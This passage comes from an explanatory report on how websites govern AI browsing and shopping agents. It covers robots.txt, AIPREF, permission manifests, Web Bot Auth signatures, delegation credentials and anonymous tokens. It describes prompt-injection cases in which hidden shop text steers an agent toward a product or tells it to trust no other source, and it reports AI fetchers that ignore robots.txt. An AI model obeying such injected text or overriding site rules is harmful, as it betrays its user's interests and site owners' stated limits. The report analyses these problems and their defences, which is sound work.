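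A different approach is to limit what the agent can do, on the assumption that it will sometimes obey the attacker. *ceLLMate* describes a browser sandbox, a layer of software that blocks actions the user's task doesn't require. The researchers tested it by replacing the agent with scripts that carried out 12 of WASP's attacks on GitLab directly, as if the attacker had full control of the agent, and the sandbox blocked all 12.

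This works however persuasive the injected text is, but someone has to define which actions each task needs, and the test covered only one site. It also can't protect a user from a bad choice within the task, because buying headphones B requires the same permissions as buying headphones A.

An agent can also ask the user before it pays. This should prevent many large losses, and it would catch the insurance if the confirmation listed every item. But there is little public evidence on how well this works. People fell for dark patterns in 31% of the *DECEPTICON* tasks, so a person who quickly approves a total of 92 euros may miss the extra 12. A confirmation that shows only the chosen headphones also wouldn't reveal that the agent rejected a cheaper pair because of hidden text. To check that, the user would need to see the alternatives and the reasons for the choice.

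### Where optimisation becomes deception

Writing for AI readers can help both a shop and its customers, for example by putting a price in text when an agent can't read it in a picture. Google classifies some text addressed to AI systems as "helpful guidance", such as an author's request that a summary include relevant context. Unit 42 gives similar guidance in its article, asking AI agents to treat the attacks it describes as educational and not to follow them.

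Site owners can also argue that persuasion is a normal part of selling. A shop may put its most profitable headphones in the window, and nobody expects it to recommend a competitor. Owners who want to keep scrapers out may see a hidden instruction as fairer than blocking everyone, especially since scrapers can ignore robots.txt. Thousands of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found were attempts to protect content or personal data.

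The user's objection is that an agent is acting on someone's instructions, and a shop that adds text to replace them is interfering in a relationship it isn't part of. Hiding the text makes this worse because the user can't see it by visiting the page. Even a true statement can interfere in this way if it comes with an order to ignore other sources. Khodayari and colleagues found 541 injections on one site with instructions for AI systems to treat its pages as authoritative and trust no other source.

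A reasonable test is whether the shop would willingly show the user everything it tells the agent, including what it wants the agent to do. A machine-readable price passes, and so does a true bestseller claim, even if it makes the agent pay a little more than it should. A hidden instruction to choose B fails, and so does a false claim of 10,000 buyers, whether or not people can see it. The preselected insurance also fails because, although it is visible, it depends on the customer not noticing it.

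Google draws a similar line in practice. It says helpful guidance could easily turn malicious if it added misinformation or tried to send the user to another website. The hard cases are instructions that are neither false nor hidden, such as a request to mention the shop's own products first. An agent could reasonably treat these as the seller's opinion and tell the user about them.

Sellers don't necessarily benefit from manipulating AI assistants. Buecheler and colleagues cite earlier research in which specially written pages made AI search assistants promote one seller's products and discredit competitors'. As more sellers used the technique, the assistants recommended everyone's products less often. Each seller had a reason to manipulate the assistants whatever the others did, but all of them would have sold more if none had done so.

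## Proposed standards: stating what agents may do

A site owner can publish rules for agents instead of blocking or tricking them. These rules usually go in robots.txt, which suits agents badly because it only covers fetching pages. A shop can use it to ask crawlers to stay out of `/checkout/`, but can't use it to permit agents to fill a basket while forbidding them to pay, because the format has no terms for clicking, posting, buying or using an account.

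Robots.txt also doesn't cover what a company does with a page after fetching it, as Google explained in an October 2026 video (described in Southern 2026, *Google's Illyes*).

Newer formats try to fill these gaps. A shop that sells headphones could use them to tell AI companies and agents different things:

| Format | What the shop could state |
|---|---|
| robots.txt | Crawlers should stay out of the checkout pages |
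| AIPREF | AI companies may use our pages in answers, but not for training |
| Content Signals | The same, in Cloudflare's wording |
| llms.txt | Our product list and returns policy are good places to start |
| agent-permissions.json | An agent may fill a basket but must ask its user before paying |
| WebMCP | An agent can search our stock by calling this function |

### Does robots.txt apply when a user asks?

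AI companies disagree about whether fetchers acting on a user's request should obey robots.txt. Anthropic's fetcher obeys the file, while OpenAI's may not. Perplexity's generally ignores it, according to Search Engine Journal. Google writes that its user-triggered fetchers "generally ignore robots.txt rules". These include its browsing agents, which use the name Google-Agent, according to PPC Land's *Google-Agent joins the crawler list as AI browsing gets an official identity*. Googlebot, which crawls without a user waiting, always obeys the file.

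The companies that ignore it argue that the user made the request. This is convincing if the user pastes a link to a particular hotel. But if the user only asks for a cheap hotel in Lisbon, the vendor's software picks the twenty pages to open, so it acts more like a crawler.

Measurements of compliance with robots.txt seem to conflict. Known Agents reports that bots follow it 98.5% of the time on the sites in its index. But that average covers all bots, and on-demand fetchers account for only 3.8% of bot traffic on those sites. If the average is weighted by traffic, it could be above 96% even if fetchers ignored every rule.

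Figures for individual bots look much worse. Search Engine Journal reports that ChatGPT-User opened disallowed pages on nearly half of the European sites whose rules named it. Bytespider and Youbot did the same on a similar share of the sites that named them. Counting by site can exaggerate the problem, since a site counts even if the bot opened only one forbidden page, but the figures show that owners can't rely on a rule against ChatGPT-User.

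Many site owners may not realise that OpenAI's ChatGPT-User fetcher might not follow robots.txt. Known Agents' *What is ChatGPT-User?* lists the fetcher as expected to follow it, despite OpenAI's wording, and reports that 15% of the top websites Known Agents tracks have rules for the fetcher.

The disagreement also penalises people whose agents follow sites' rules. According to Search Engine Journal's figures, 26% of North American sites disallow Claude-User and 26% disallow Perplexity-User. In Europe, the shares are 9% and 13%. People using Claude can't get pages from sites that disallow it, while people using Perplexity may still get pages from sites that disallow Perplexity-User.

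### AIPREF: what AI companies may do with a page

In January 2025 the IETF, the standards body behind robots.txt, set up a working group called AI Preferences, or AIPREF. It aims to let website owners state how AI companies may use their content, whichever program collects it.

The group is working on two documents. Keller and Thomson (2026), in *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences*, define three uses that an owner can allow or refuse:

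- `train-ai` means using a page to change what a generative AI model has learned.
- `ai-use` means giving a page to a generative model as input, unless the user provided the page directly.
- `search` means showing a page in an application that mainly directs people to pages. The result must link to the original, and any excerpt must help the user judge its relevance. AI-written summaries don't count as search.

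The other document, *Associating AI Usage Preferences with Content in HTTP* by Illyes and Thomson (2026), sets out how to attach these choices to content. The owner can put them in robots.txt or in a header that the server sends with the page. A hotel that welcomes AI answers but not training could add this to its robots.txt:

```
User-agent: *
Content-Usage: train-ai=n, ai-use=y, search=y
```

If the hotel leaves out a category, its preference is "unknown", and each AI company decides what to do. If two statements about the same page conflict, the refusal applies. The search category also overrides the other two, so this hotel still lets a company train a model on its pages if the company uses the model only for search.

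For agents, `ai-use` matters most. Suppose the hotel sets it to `n`, and an agent finds the hotel's page while looking for somewhere cheap to stay in Lisbon. Reading the page into the model goes against the hotel's preference. If the user copies the page's text into the chat, the preference doesn't apply, because the user provided the text. Keller and Thomson list as an open question whether it applies when the user gives the agent a link. The vendors disagree on the same question for robots.txt.

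The group has struggled to agree. It planned to finish in September 2025, but the response to its final call for comments that month wasn't what it expected, according to the IETF's *Enabling Publishers to Express Preferences for AI Crawlers* (2025). It then aimed for August 2026, but the September 2026 version of the vocabulary still carries a warning that its contents don't reflect consensus. Cooper's *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* (2026) reports that the group has nearly settled the definitions of training and search. The group is still arguing over the category that covers AI answers and agents.

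Even a finished standard wouldn't force anyone to comply. Keller and Thomson write that "preferences are not a security mechanism" and let the recipient decide whether to follow them. In the European Union, however, a company that ignores them could break a commitment it has made. Cooper notes that most of the largest American and European model companies have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which commits them to respect machine-readable preferences.

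### A shared way to refuse training

On 30 October 2026, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic announced support for a simpler signal that covers only training. Kevin Kelley, an engineer at Anthropic, describes it in *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*. The owner writes an ordinary robots.txt group, but puts the name of a use where the name of a crawler would normally go:

```
User-agent: __usage_ai-training
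Disallow: /
Allow: /press-kit/
```

This disallows training on everything except the press kit. Owners no longer have to list every company's training crawler, and older crawlers can still read the file because its grammar hasn't changed.

The signal isn't in force yet. *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Microsoft will start honouring it on 1 February 2027 and Google plans to do so early that year. Anthropic has begun the work but has given no date. In *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences*, OpenAI promises support "in the coming months" and says its existing crawler controls will continue to apply.

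Kelley's draft has no formal standing at the IETF, where anyone can submit one. But Cooper points out that adoption by the four largest search and AI providers could make it the standard in practice. AIPREF has worked on its two documents for nearly two years, and Lumar's *AIPREF Content-Usage* still rated their adoption as "specification only" in October. By contrast, Kelley's signal had four large companies behind it when he submitted it. A proposed standard can show that a rule is possible to write and read, but these companies' decisions will largely determine whether it has any effect.

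The signal does little to govern agents, because an agent that reads a page to answer a question isn't training on it. Cooper also criticises the lack of a matching signal for search, since two of the companies behind the proposal control almost the entire search market.

Rijo reports that at Google the signal will also keep a site out of Gemini answers that cite web pages, though not out of ordinary search results. A hotel that uses the signal only to object to training would therefore be left out of some of the answers its customers read.

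### Content Signals and llms.txt

Content Signals is Cloudflare's format for the same purpose. The site owner adds a line such as `Content-Signal: search=yes, ai-train=no` to robots.txt. A third signal, `ai-input`, covers the use of a page in AI answers, much like AIPREF's `ai-use`. A version reached the IETF (2025) as a draft, but Lumar, which sells website scanning, doesn't consider Content Signals on track to become an internet standard.

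Unlike the IETF, Cloudflare can block companies that ignore its customers' signals. But it first has to find out which companies those are, and a site's logs don't show what a company does with a page after fetching it.

An llms.txt file gives directions instead of permissions. It is written in Markdown, which marks headings and links with a few symbols. A shop's file might look like this:

```
# Example Audio
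> Headphones and speakers, delivered within the EU.

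## Main pages
- [Headphones](/headphones.html.md): models, prices and stock
- [Returns](/returns.html.md): 30 days, free of charge
```

The links lead to Markdown copies of the shop's pages, without the menus, scripts or layout code that a model would otherwise have to process. An agent that ignores the file has to navigate the site as a person would. Llms.txt is far more common than any of the newer rules, with 17% of popular sites publishing one. It is also easier for site owners to accept because it restricts nobody.

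### A permission file for clicks and purchases

*Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (Marro, Chan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a file of rules for agent actions that robots.txt doesn't cover. A site would publish it at a fixed address, `/.well-known/agent-permissions.json`. A page could link to its own version, which would replace the site-wide one on that page.

Most of the file consists of resource rules. Each rule names an action, such as `read_content`, `click_element` or `submit_form`, and the part of the page it applies to. The owner picks out that part with the selectors that web designers use for styling, where `*` means everything and `#pay` means the element with the label "pay". The rule then allows or forbids the action and can add conditions, such as a maximum rate, certain times of day or a person's approval.

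A shop that lets agents browse at a limited speed, but wants a person to approve each payment, could publish this:

```
{
  "metadata": {
    "schema_version": "1.0",
    "last_updated": "2026-12-01",
    "author": "Example Audio"
  },
  "resource_rules": [
    { "verb": "read_content", "selector": "*", "allowed": true },
    { "verb": "follow_link", "selector": "*", "allowed": true,
      "modifiers": {
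        "rate_limit": { "max_requests": 60, "window_seconds": 3600 }
      } },
    { "verb": "click_element", "selector": "#pay", "allowed": true,
      "modifiers": { "human_in_the_loop": true } }
  ],
  "action_guidelines": [
    { "directive": "MUST NOT",
      "description": "Post product reviews." }
  ]
}
```

Suppose an agent comes to this shop for headphones. It may read any page. If it has already followed 60 links in the past hour, the software that controls its browser makes it wait before following another. When the agent tries to click the payment button, the software holds the click until the user approves.

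These rules don't rely on the language model to follow them, because the browser software checks each action before it reaches the page. This could also help against prompt injection. If hidden text causes the model to try to pay immediately, the software still waits for the user's approval.

The guideline about reviews is weaker. No selector can describe every way of posting a review, so the owner states the rule in ordinary language and the agent's software adds it to the model's instructions. The model may misunderstand or ignore it. A dishonest site could also use this part of the file for prompt injection, so Marro and colleagues advise developers to treat it as untrusted text.

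The resource rules have gaps too. If a customer can also pay by pressing Enter, the shop needs another rule for `submit_form`. If a redesign changes the button's label from "pay" to "buy", the payment rule no longer matches anything. And a limit that each agent applies to itself doesn't cap the total, since a thousand agents that all follow it could still follow 60,000 links an hour.

Marro and colleagues have built a Python library that lets agents apply such files, and a tool that writes them from instructions like "don't let agents register an account". These show that the format can work, but the researchers acknowledge that the proposal's impact depends on whether shops publish the files and agent vendors read them.

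Marro and colleagues expect the format to suit shops, booking services and documentation sites, which benefit when an agent completes a task. They think it is less suitable for a magazine funded by advertising, because even an agent that follows the site's rules can cost it revenue. Such sites may prefer schemes that charge agents for access.

The user's interests are less secure because the site writes the rules. Requiring approval before payment protects both the user and the shop. But a shop that pre-ticks a box to add 12 euros of insurance could forbid agents to click that box, and an obedient agent would then have to buy the insurance, give up or hand control to its user. A shop could also forbid agents to read customer reviews. A vendor that supports these files therefore needs to tell users when a rule has stopped the agent from doing what they asked.

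### A separate interface for agents

A site can also offer agents a separate interface, so that they don't need to operate pages designed for people. The Markdown copies that llms.txt links to are a simple example. Some servers send Markdown from a page's usual address if the visitor requests it.

For actions, the site can offer tools, which are functions that an agent calls directly. Many of these tools use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), Anthropic's standard for connecting AI systems to outside software. According to Bandara and colleagues, Microsoft's NLWeb, which lets a website answer questions in ordinary language, also makes the site available through MCP.

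WebMCP, a proposal from engineers at Google and Microsoft, puts the tools in the web page itself. The page's scripts register each tool with the browser, listing its name, what it does and what information it needs. A hotel might offer a tool called `search_rooms` that takes a date, a number of nights and a maximum price. An agent in the user's browser could call it once and get a list of rooms, instead of working through a calendar and several menus.

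Marro and colleagues consider such interfaces almost always better than clicking through pages, and their permission file has a section where a site can list them. An agent that uses one is less likely to break when the site's design changes, and the site can control and record exactly what the agent does. Marro and colleagues also see growing use of MCP in browsers and web pages. But many sites have no such interface, or one that covers only some of their functions, so agents must still be able to use ordinary pages.

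The user gains speed and probably accuracy, but loses an independent view of the site. Suppose the hotel's page shows people eight rooms, but `search_rooms` returns only the three most profitable. The agent may faithfully recommend the cheapest of the three even though the page lists a cheaper one. An audit that compares two copies of the same page wouldn't catch this, because the tool returns a list of rooms rather than a page.

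The agent could check by opening the ordinary page before it pays and comparing the rooms and the total price. This takes one or two extra page loads, which is little work for a purchase as large as a hotel room. This check works only if the site keeps a full page for people and lets the agent see it. Bandara and colleagues want human and agent versions to exist side by side during a transition to a web that publishes for agents first. If sites neglect the human version, the user will have less to check the agent's answer against.

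### Do voluntary rules bind only the honest?

The rules in these formats are voluntary, so a dishonest operator can ignore them. Marro and colleagues accept this but argue that the rules are still useful because they help a site distinguish agents that cooperate from those that don't. Many sites now block anything that looks automated. If they published rules, they could admit agents that follow them and focus on blocking the others.

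This works only for rules that a site can check. The headphone shop can count how many links an agent follows, if it can tell which requests come from the same agent. It can often detect a click on a forbidden button. But it can't tell whether a person approved a payment or the agent just reported that one had. A scraper that collects the shop's prices for a competitor can also look like a customer's agent if it stays under 60 links an hour, or like a hundred such agents if it spreads its requests over a hundred IP addresses.

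The company that filters the site's traffic also has to take the rules into account. The audits found that published rules already often differ from what is actually blocked. If an agent reads a shop's permission file, follows it and still gets an error page from Cloudflare, its vendor has no reason to keep supporting the format.

Marro and colleagues put more hope in defaults. If the common software for building agents checks the permission file automatically, a developer has to turn off the check to ignore the file, and a well-known company that does so risks its reputation. The major search engines' consistent obedience to robots.txt gives this argument some support, but they also depend on site owners to let them crawl. OpenAI, also a well-known company, stopped promising that ChatGPT-User would follow robots.txt, and most sites still serve that fetcher. Vendors are more likely to follow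 the new rules if sites deny access to agents that break them.

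## Proposed protocols: proving who an agent is and whom it serves

A site can reward agents that follow its rules only if it can tell them from impostors. Checking network addresses works well for large companies' agents, but a small developer usually rents servers whose addresses belong to someone else. Buying a dedicated block of addresses is expensive and slow, as Meunier and Major point out in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026). Their draft defines Web Bot Auth, which lets an agent sign its requests so that sites can recognise it from any address.

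The signature identifies the agent but not the person using it. If one of a vendor's million users tries stolen cards at a hotel, the hotel would like to block that user without blocking the others. If an agent orders headphones, the shop would like to verify that a customer agreed to pay. Web Bot Auth provides no way to do either, so companies and researchers have proposed further protocols.

### How an agent signs a request

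Web Bot Auth relies on a pair of matching keys. The agent vendor makes signatures with the private key, which it keeps secret. Anyone can check the signatures with the public key, which the vendor publishes in a directory, normally a small file on its own domain at `/.well-known/http-message-signatures-directory`.

Suppose an agent from agent.example wants to see room 12 at a hotel in Lisbon. Its request might look like this, with the key's name and the signature shortened and the longest line split up:

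```
GET /rooms/12 HTTP/1.1
Host: hotel.example
Signature-Agent: sig1="https://agent.example"
Signature-Input: sig1=("@method" "@authority" "@path"
    "signature-agent";key="sig1");
    created=1796464800;expires=1796465100;
    keyid="poqkLG...";tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig1=:jdq0Sq...:
```

The first two lines are an ordinary page request. The `Signature-Agent` line gives the domain where the hotel can find the agent's public keys. `Signature-Input` lists the parts of the request that the agent signed: the method (GET, which fetches a page), the hotel's domain, the path to the room and the `Signature-Agent` value. It also gives the start and end of the signature's validity in seconds since 1970, here 10:00 and 10:05 UTC on 5 December 2026. The agent's software writes all these values in a fixed format and computes the signature from them with the private key.

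The hotel's server, or the intermediary in front of it, then checks the request in four steps:

1. It fetches the directory from agent.example, unless it already has a recent copy.
2. It picks the public key that matches `keyid`.
3. It writes out the signed values again from the request it received and uses the public key to check the signature against them.
4. It checks that the signature hasn't expired.

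If someone changes the path to `/rooms/13` on the way, the third step fails. It also fails for an impostor who claims to come from agent.example but doesn't have the private key. If the directory is offline and the hotel has no copy of the key, the hotel can't tell whether the request is genuine. Meunier and Major advise sites to treat such a request as "unverified" rather than forged.

Someone who gets hold of a signed request, perhaps from a careless proxy, can reuse the signature until it expires. How much harm this does depends on what the agent signed:

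| Signed parts | What a copied signature allows |
|---|---|
| The site's domain (the usual minimum) | Any request to that site, including one that submits a form |
| Domain, method and path | The same kind of request to the same path, with different form contents |
| Method, full address and a digest of the contents | An exact repeat |

A digest is a short code computed from the contents, so it changes if the contents change. The draft recommends that signatures last no longer than 24 hours. A site can also ask the agent for a single-use number and reject any request that repeats it.

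### What the hotel learns from a valid signature

A valid signature shows that the sender holds the private key matching a public key published at agent.example. If the hotel knows which company owns that domain, it knows whose agent is visiting. The signature doesn't show which customer sent the agent or why, and it doesn't guarantee that the agent will behave. Reyzelman (2026), in *Intent, Not Identity*, compares such systems to knowing who is knocking without knowing whether to open the door. If hidden text on a page tricks the agent into buying something, its signature on that purchase is as valid as on one the user wanted.

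The signature does let the hotel remember how an agent behaved last time. The hotel attaches that history to the directory's address rather than to a particular key, so a vendor can replace its keys without losing it. Meunier and Major designed the protocol for honest operators who want sites to recognise them, so it doesn't stop an abusive operator from abandoning one address and starting again with another.

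They also warn against drawing conclusions from a missing signature. Most web requests are unsigned, including those from ordinary browsers, so an unsigned visitor could be a person, an old crawler or a new agent. By contrast, *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing for managers of public services and businesses, includes a checklist for agents' requests that reads "No signature, no entry". Loosemore accepts that this covers only part of the problem, because an agent in the user's own browser may look exactly like the user.

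Signing suits cloud agents best because their vendors can keep the private key on their own servers. If a vendor put the same key in every copy of a browser extension, users could extract it and sign anything they liked. An agent running on the user's computer would need its own key or have to request each signature from the vendor's server.

Web Bot Auth is already in use but isn't a finished standard. Cloudflare proposed it in May 2025, according to PPC Land's *Cloudflare partners with Visa and Mastercard to secure AI agent shopping*. The *DRAFT Charter* for the IETF group working on it lists April 2026 as the planned date for submitting a specification for approval. In September the specification was still a working draft, by then with one author from Cloudflare (Meunier) and one from Google (Major). Cloudflare checks Web Bot Auth signatures for its customers, and Visa and Mastercard have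 built on them. The browser rental company Browserbase has tried signed identities with pilot customers. It compares the signature to a passport and acknowledges that it is useful only where someone accepts it.

### Who decides which signatures count

Once the hotel has verified that a request comes from agent.example, it still has to decide whether to admit that agent. Few hotels will research every vendor themselves, so they are likely to rely on registries, which are lists of known agents and the addresses of their key directories. A site that uses a registry still fetches the keys from each vendor's own domain, so the registry's operator can't easily forge an agent's identity, though it can leave an agent out.

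Agent Community, a website about AI agents, supports the protocol but objects that Cloudflare's programme for deciding which signed agents to trust is "centralized and curated". A vendor has to apply to Cloudflare for its agent to be recognised as a "Verified Bot" or "Signed Agent". Because so many sites are behind Cloudflare, a rejected agent could lose access to much of the web, including sites whose owners have never heard of it.

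The working group anticipated this problem and wrote in its draft charter that the design "should not introduce any new 'choke points'". It also asked for particular attention to barriers facing new agents and sites. The protocol mostly meets this aim. A site and an agent don't need any earlier contact, and any site can check signatures without Cloudflare. A developer doesn't necessarily need their own domain either, because the draft also accepts a key file at an ordinary web address, such as a page on a shared host.

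However, a new agent with a valid signature is still unknown to every site it visits. The draft charter leaves out how sites share information about agents' reputations, and a choke point would probably form there. If most site owners use their intermediary's default list, an open standard for signatures won't help a small vendor much. Competing registries and owners who let unknown signed agents earn trust, starting at a low request rate, would help more. Many sites already refuse ChatGPT-User when it can't prove its identity, so an open-source agent that can sign its requests may still be better off than it is today.

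### One abusive customer behind a shared agent

In November 2026, Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) described cloud agents as intermediaries that hide the user from the site. Rijo (2026) summarizes the argument in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*. For example, Cloudflare says that the site bears the cost when a customer disputes an order that an agent placed. Cloudflare proposes that the relationship between users and sites, and everyone's responsibility for security, "must be upheld regardless of intermediation".

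A hotel should be able to recognise a returning guest and hold her responsible for what she does, whether she comes herself or sends an agent. The agent's vendor should be accountable too, since an agent can work around the clock and do many things at once. Cloudflare announced a coalition called Trusted Agent Delegation to take these ideas to standards bodies, but it hasn't named the members.

Cloudflare argues that sites will no longer be able to block intermediaries once most traffic comes from agents. That is a long way off on current counts, and many sites would still lose little by refusing agents. Cloudflare sells its services to site owners, which may be why its list of 14 problems is mostly about their costs, though customers also have a problem when their agents get blocked.

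The day before, Cloudflare's *See the agents, set the terms* (2026) had introduced tools that site owners could use immediately. According to AiSeek's *Cloudflare adds personal-agent analytics across security and account-abuse tools* (2026), owners can see which personal agents visit and can allow each one, block it, or block it only on pages with ads. They can also act against a single account, using what Cloudflare calls a Hashed User ID.

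When someone logs in to a site with this feature, Cloudflare uses a cryptographic function to turn the username into a string of characters. Lee explains in *Announcing Cloudflare Account Abuse Protection* that the same username always gives the same string on that site, and that Cloudflare doesn't store the username. The site's operators can then write a rule for a single string.

Suppose 1,000 of a hotel's registered guests use Meta's agent Muse, and one of them keeps testing stolen cards. The hotel can block that guest's Hashed User ID without affecting the 999 honest guests, who could no longer use their agent there if the hotel blocked Muse entirely. The abuser can open another account, but Lee argues that creating believable new accounts slows attackers down much more than changing network addresses.

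The rule can also lock out the victim of an attack. AiSeek describes a case in which an attacker uses an agent on someone else's account. If the hotel blocks everything from that account, it stops both the attacker and the guest. The hotel can avoid some of these mistakes by checking which agents the guest has used before, which Cloudflare now shows for each account.

A more basic limitation is that the identifier depends on a login. An agent comparing twenty hotels usually has no account at most of them, and guest checkout gives Cloudflare no username to convert. Most small sites also can't use the tool, since Cloudflare's *Account Abuse Protection* offers it only to large customers with a particular bot-management plan, as an early release they must switch on.

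### How far the identifier links a person's visits

Suppose Ana uses ana@example.com at a hotel and at a headphone shop. The two sites get different Hashed User IDs for her, so they can't connect her visits by comparing the IDs. Within the hotel's site, however, one ID covers everything she does under that account, whether she uses her phone, her laptop or several agents. Cloudflare's dashboard can show her locations, devices, browsers and recent logins together.

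The hotel could already link most of this because Ana had logged in. It now also has a record of which agents act for her, which might help it spot a thief but also reveals something about her habits. Despite the different strings, the hotel and the shop could still match their customer lists directly, because both have her email address. The hashing mainly limits what someone can learn from Cloudflare's security records alone.

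Cloudflare must handle the username to convert it, so Ana has to trust its statement that it doesn't keep a copy. She also can't easily tell whether a site has switched the feature on.

### A permission that the shop can check

Even if a shop knows both the agent and the account, it doesn't know what the customer agreed to. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South et al., 2025) proposes a delegation credential, a signed statement in which a user gives a particular agent limited authority. The credential identifies the agent, sets out its permissions and includes information about the user. It builds on two widely used protocols, OAuth 2.0, which lets people give an app limited access to an account without sharing a password, and OpenID Connect, which lets one service confirm to another who has logged in.

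Ana might tell her agent to buy wireless headphones for less than 100 euros by Sunday evening. In a simplified form, the credential could be:

```
user:       Ana, customer 4821 at Example Audio
agent:      https://agent.example
may:        buy one pair of wireless headphones
max_total:  100 EUR, including delivery and extras
expires:    2026-12-06 20:00 UTC
signature:  (made with a key that Ana controls)
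```

South and colleagues want to let people give permissions in ordinary language, which software then converts into exact rules. Ana should see the rules before she signs, because the conversion can go wrong. If she asks for "something cheap for running", for example, the software has to pick a price limit for her.

When the order arrives, the shop needs to check that the credential is genuine, that the agent named in it signed the request, that the order falls within the permission, and that Ana hasn't cancelled that permission. Loosemore recommends that organisations also apply their own limits, such as a spending cap, and ask the customer again before anything unusual or irreversible. The organisation then sends the customer a receipt so she can see what the agent did and challenge it.

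These checks would limit the damage from prompt injection. If hidden text causes Ana's agent to try to buy a 500-euro gift card, the shop should refuse the order. But like the browser sandbox, the checks can't stop the agent from making a bad choice that Ana's permission allows, such as buying the more expensive headphones B or, unless she had ruled out extras, buying pair A with the 12-euro insurance.

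If Ana's agent can use her signing key freely, a hijacked agent can grant itself a broader permission. Her bank, phone or browser could hold the key instead and show her each permission before signing it. This takes some effort from Ana, but much less than approving every click.

A credential can also reveal too much. If the shop can see that Ana will pay up to 100 euros, it has a reason to quote her agent 99. A payment company could check the limit without revealing it to the shop, or the agent could show the credential only after the shop has committed to a price.

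Some tasks need a chain of permissions. Meunier and Major give an example in which a user's agent fetches a page through another company's cloud browser. Both sign the request, so the site can tell that both took part, but not whether the agent authorised the browser to act for it, because Web Bot Auth doesn't cover delegation. The Decentralized Identity Foundation lists such chains as a requirement for delegation. It also wants people to be able to pass on only part of their authority, revoke it later, and use it between organisations that don't trust each other.

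Standards bodies are still working on how agents can prove who they are and whom they serve. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports that agent identity came up in several sessions at the IETF's meeting in San Francisco, including one on delegation and keeping a traceable record of what agents do. She notes that standards groups have worked on the underlying problems for decades.

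Governments could provide part of the system. Estonia plans to extend its digital identity and delegation services to agents, and already having these services gives it an unusual advantage. *Built for Delegation* (Ilves, 2026) explains that the plan is to let agents act with a user's authority without making them legal persons, although headlines described it as giving legal rights to AI.

### Card payments and disputed orders

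Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol and Mastercard's Agent Pay are designed to help shops distinguish approved shopping agents from malicious bots. The card networks developed them with Cloudflare, according to Lohe and Allen in *Securing agentic commerce*. Both authenticate the agent with Web Bot Auth, so a shop or its intermediary can check the agent's signature as described above.

The agent makes this signature, so it can't prove that the customer consented. Proof of consent has to come from a separate record, such as a delegation credential or an approval in her bank's app that names the shop and the amount. Card networks are well placed to link the signature to this record because the bank that issued the card already knows the customer.

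The agent's signature may not even prove what it ordered. Web Bot Auth doesn't require agents to sign the contents of a request, and an order form's contents are where the product, quantity and address normally are. For a purchase, the agent should therefore sign a digest of the contents as well, and the shop should keep the whole request. Different records would then help to settle different complaints:

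| Ana's complaint | What would help to settle it |
|---|---|
| "That wasn't my agent" | The agent's signature and her credential |
| "I asked for headphones and got speakers" | Her credential, compared with the signed order |
| "It paid too much" | Her price limit, compared with the signed total |
| "It ignored a cheaper pair" | The agent's log of the pages it read and why it chose |

In the last case, the shop may have done nothing wrong, and the vendor has the only useful evidence. Even with a protocol between shops, card networks and agents, Ana may not get that evidence unless the vendor gives her a log.

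A shop can still refuse an agent that has a trustworthy signature. PPC Land reports that Amazon and Shopify, which together control more than half of US online retail, were blocking AI agents when Cloudflare announced the partnership. They wanted to keep control over how customers find products and to protect their advertising income, and better proof of identity doesn't change those reasons.

### Limiting abuse without names

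Delegation credentials and Hashed User IDs both work best when the site knows the customer. But people normally don't log in to read an article or check a room price by hand, and they would lose privacy if they had to log in to do the same through an agent. If the site knows nothing about an agent's users, though, it may respond to an attack from a shared agent by blocking everyone who uses it, including people "who just want to order pizza", as Cloudflare puts it.

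Cloudflare suggests solving this with anonymous credentials, which let a visitor prove something to a site without revealing who she is. Privacy Pass is an existing system of this kind. An issuer that has some reason to trust Ana gives her browser a supply of tokens, and she uses one up each time a site asks for one. The issuer signs the tokens without seeing them, so even if it later compares records with the site, it can't tell which token was hers.

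One way of doing this, a blind RSA signature, works even with tiny numbers. Suppose the issuer publishes 33 and 3 and keeps 7 secret. It signs a number by raising it to the 7th power and dividing by 33, and the remainder is the signature. Anyone can check the signature by cubing it and dividing by 33, which should leave the original number as the remainder.

Ana's browser picks 5 as its token and 2 as a secret factor to disguise it:

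```
Browser disguises the token:    5 × 2³ = 40, remainder 7
Issuer signs what it receives:  7⁷ = 823,543, remainder 28
Browser removes the disguise:   28 ÷ 2 = 14
Site checks the signature:      14³ = 2,744, remainder 5
```

The issuer has seen only 7 and 28, and the site sees only 5 and 14. The issuer can't work out from 7 that the token was 5, because other tokens with other secret factors would also have produced 7. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long. The site keeps a list of used tokens so that nobody can use one twice.

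Cloudflare's *Building an open Agentic Internet* proposes that sites that already know a person, for example from logins or past purchases, issue Private Access Control Tokens. Pipeline reports that representatives of Microsoft Edge and Mozilla, which makes Firefox, have backed the project. According to SecurityBrief US, retailers and payment companies also have an interest in it because it could reduce how often fraud checks stop honest customers.

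Suppose a shop gives each established customer 50 tokens a day, and hotels require one token per search. Ana, one of those customers, can have her agent compare twenty hotels without giving any of them her name, and she will have 30 tokens left. To load a million pages of search results a day, a scraper would need the tokens of 20,000 established customers.

These simple tokens limit the volume of abuse but are much less useful against fraud, since a thief needs only one token to try a stolen card. If a hotel catches the thief, it can't tell that the next token comes from the same person. The hotel can therefore use anonymous tokens for searches but needs something like a Hashed User ID at the payment step, where the guest usually gives a name anyway.

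People can also sell their tokens or have them stolen. A cloud agent runs on the vendor's computers, so Ana would have to give the vendor her tokens. The vendor could then use them for someone else's task unless each token was tied to Ana's task.

### Proofs of personhood

The scheme's fairness depends on who gets tokens. Someone with ten years of purchases will get them more easily than a teenager, a recent immigrant or a person who pays in cash. Proof-of-personhood systems try to avoid this by checking only whether someone is a real person, and ideally whether they have already received a credential. World, for example, uses a device called the Orb to scan people's irises.

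A site could then give every person the same allowance, however many agents they use. But people have to trust the company that runs the scanner, and they can't replace an iris if something goes wrong. Such a proof also doesn't show that an agent is carrying out its user's wishes, and spammers can get one too, since they are real people.

PC Gamer's *'Increasingly the distinction between bots and humans is moot'* quotes a warning that once sites can check anonymous proofs, "what gets proven can expand". A site that starts by asking for evidence of a real customer could later demand proof of age or nationality, or accept tokens only from people with a Google account. The proofs would still hide Ana's name, but she would have to qualify for more and more credentials to browse.

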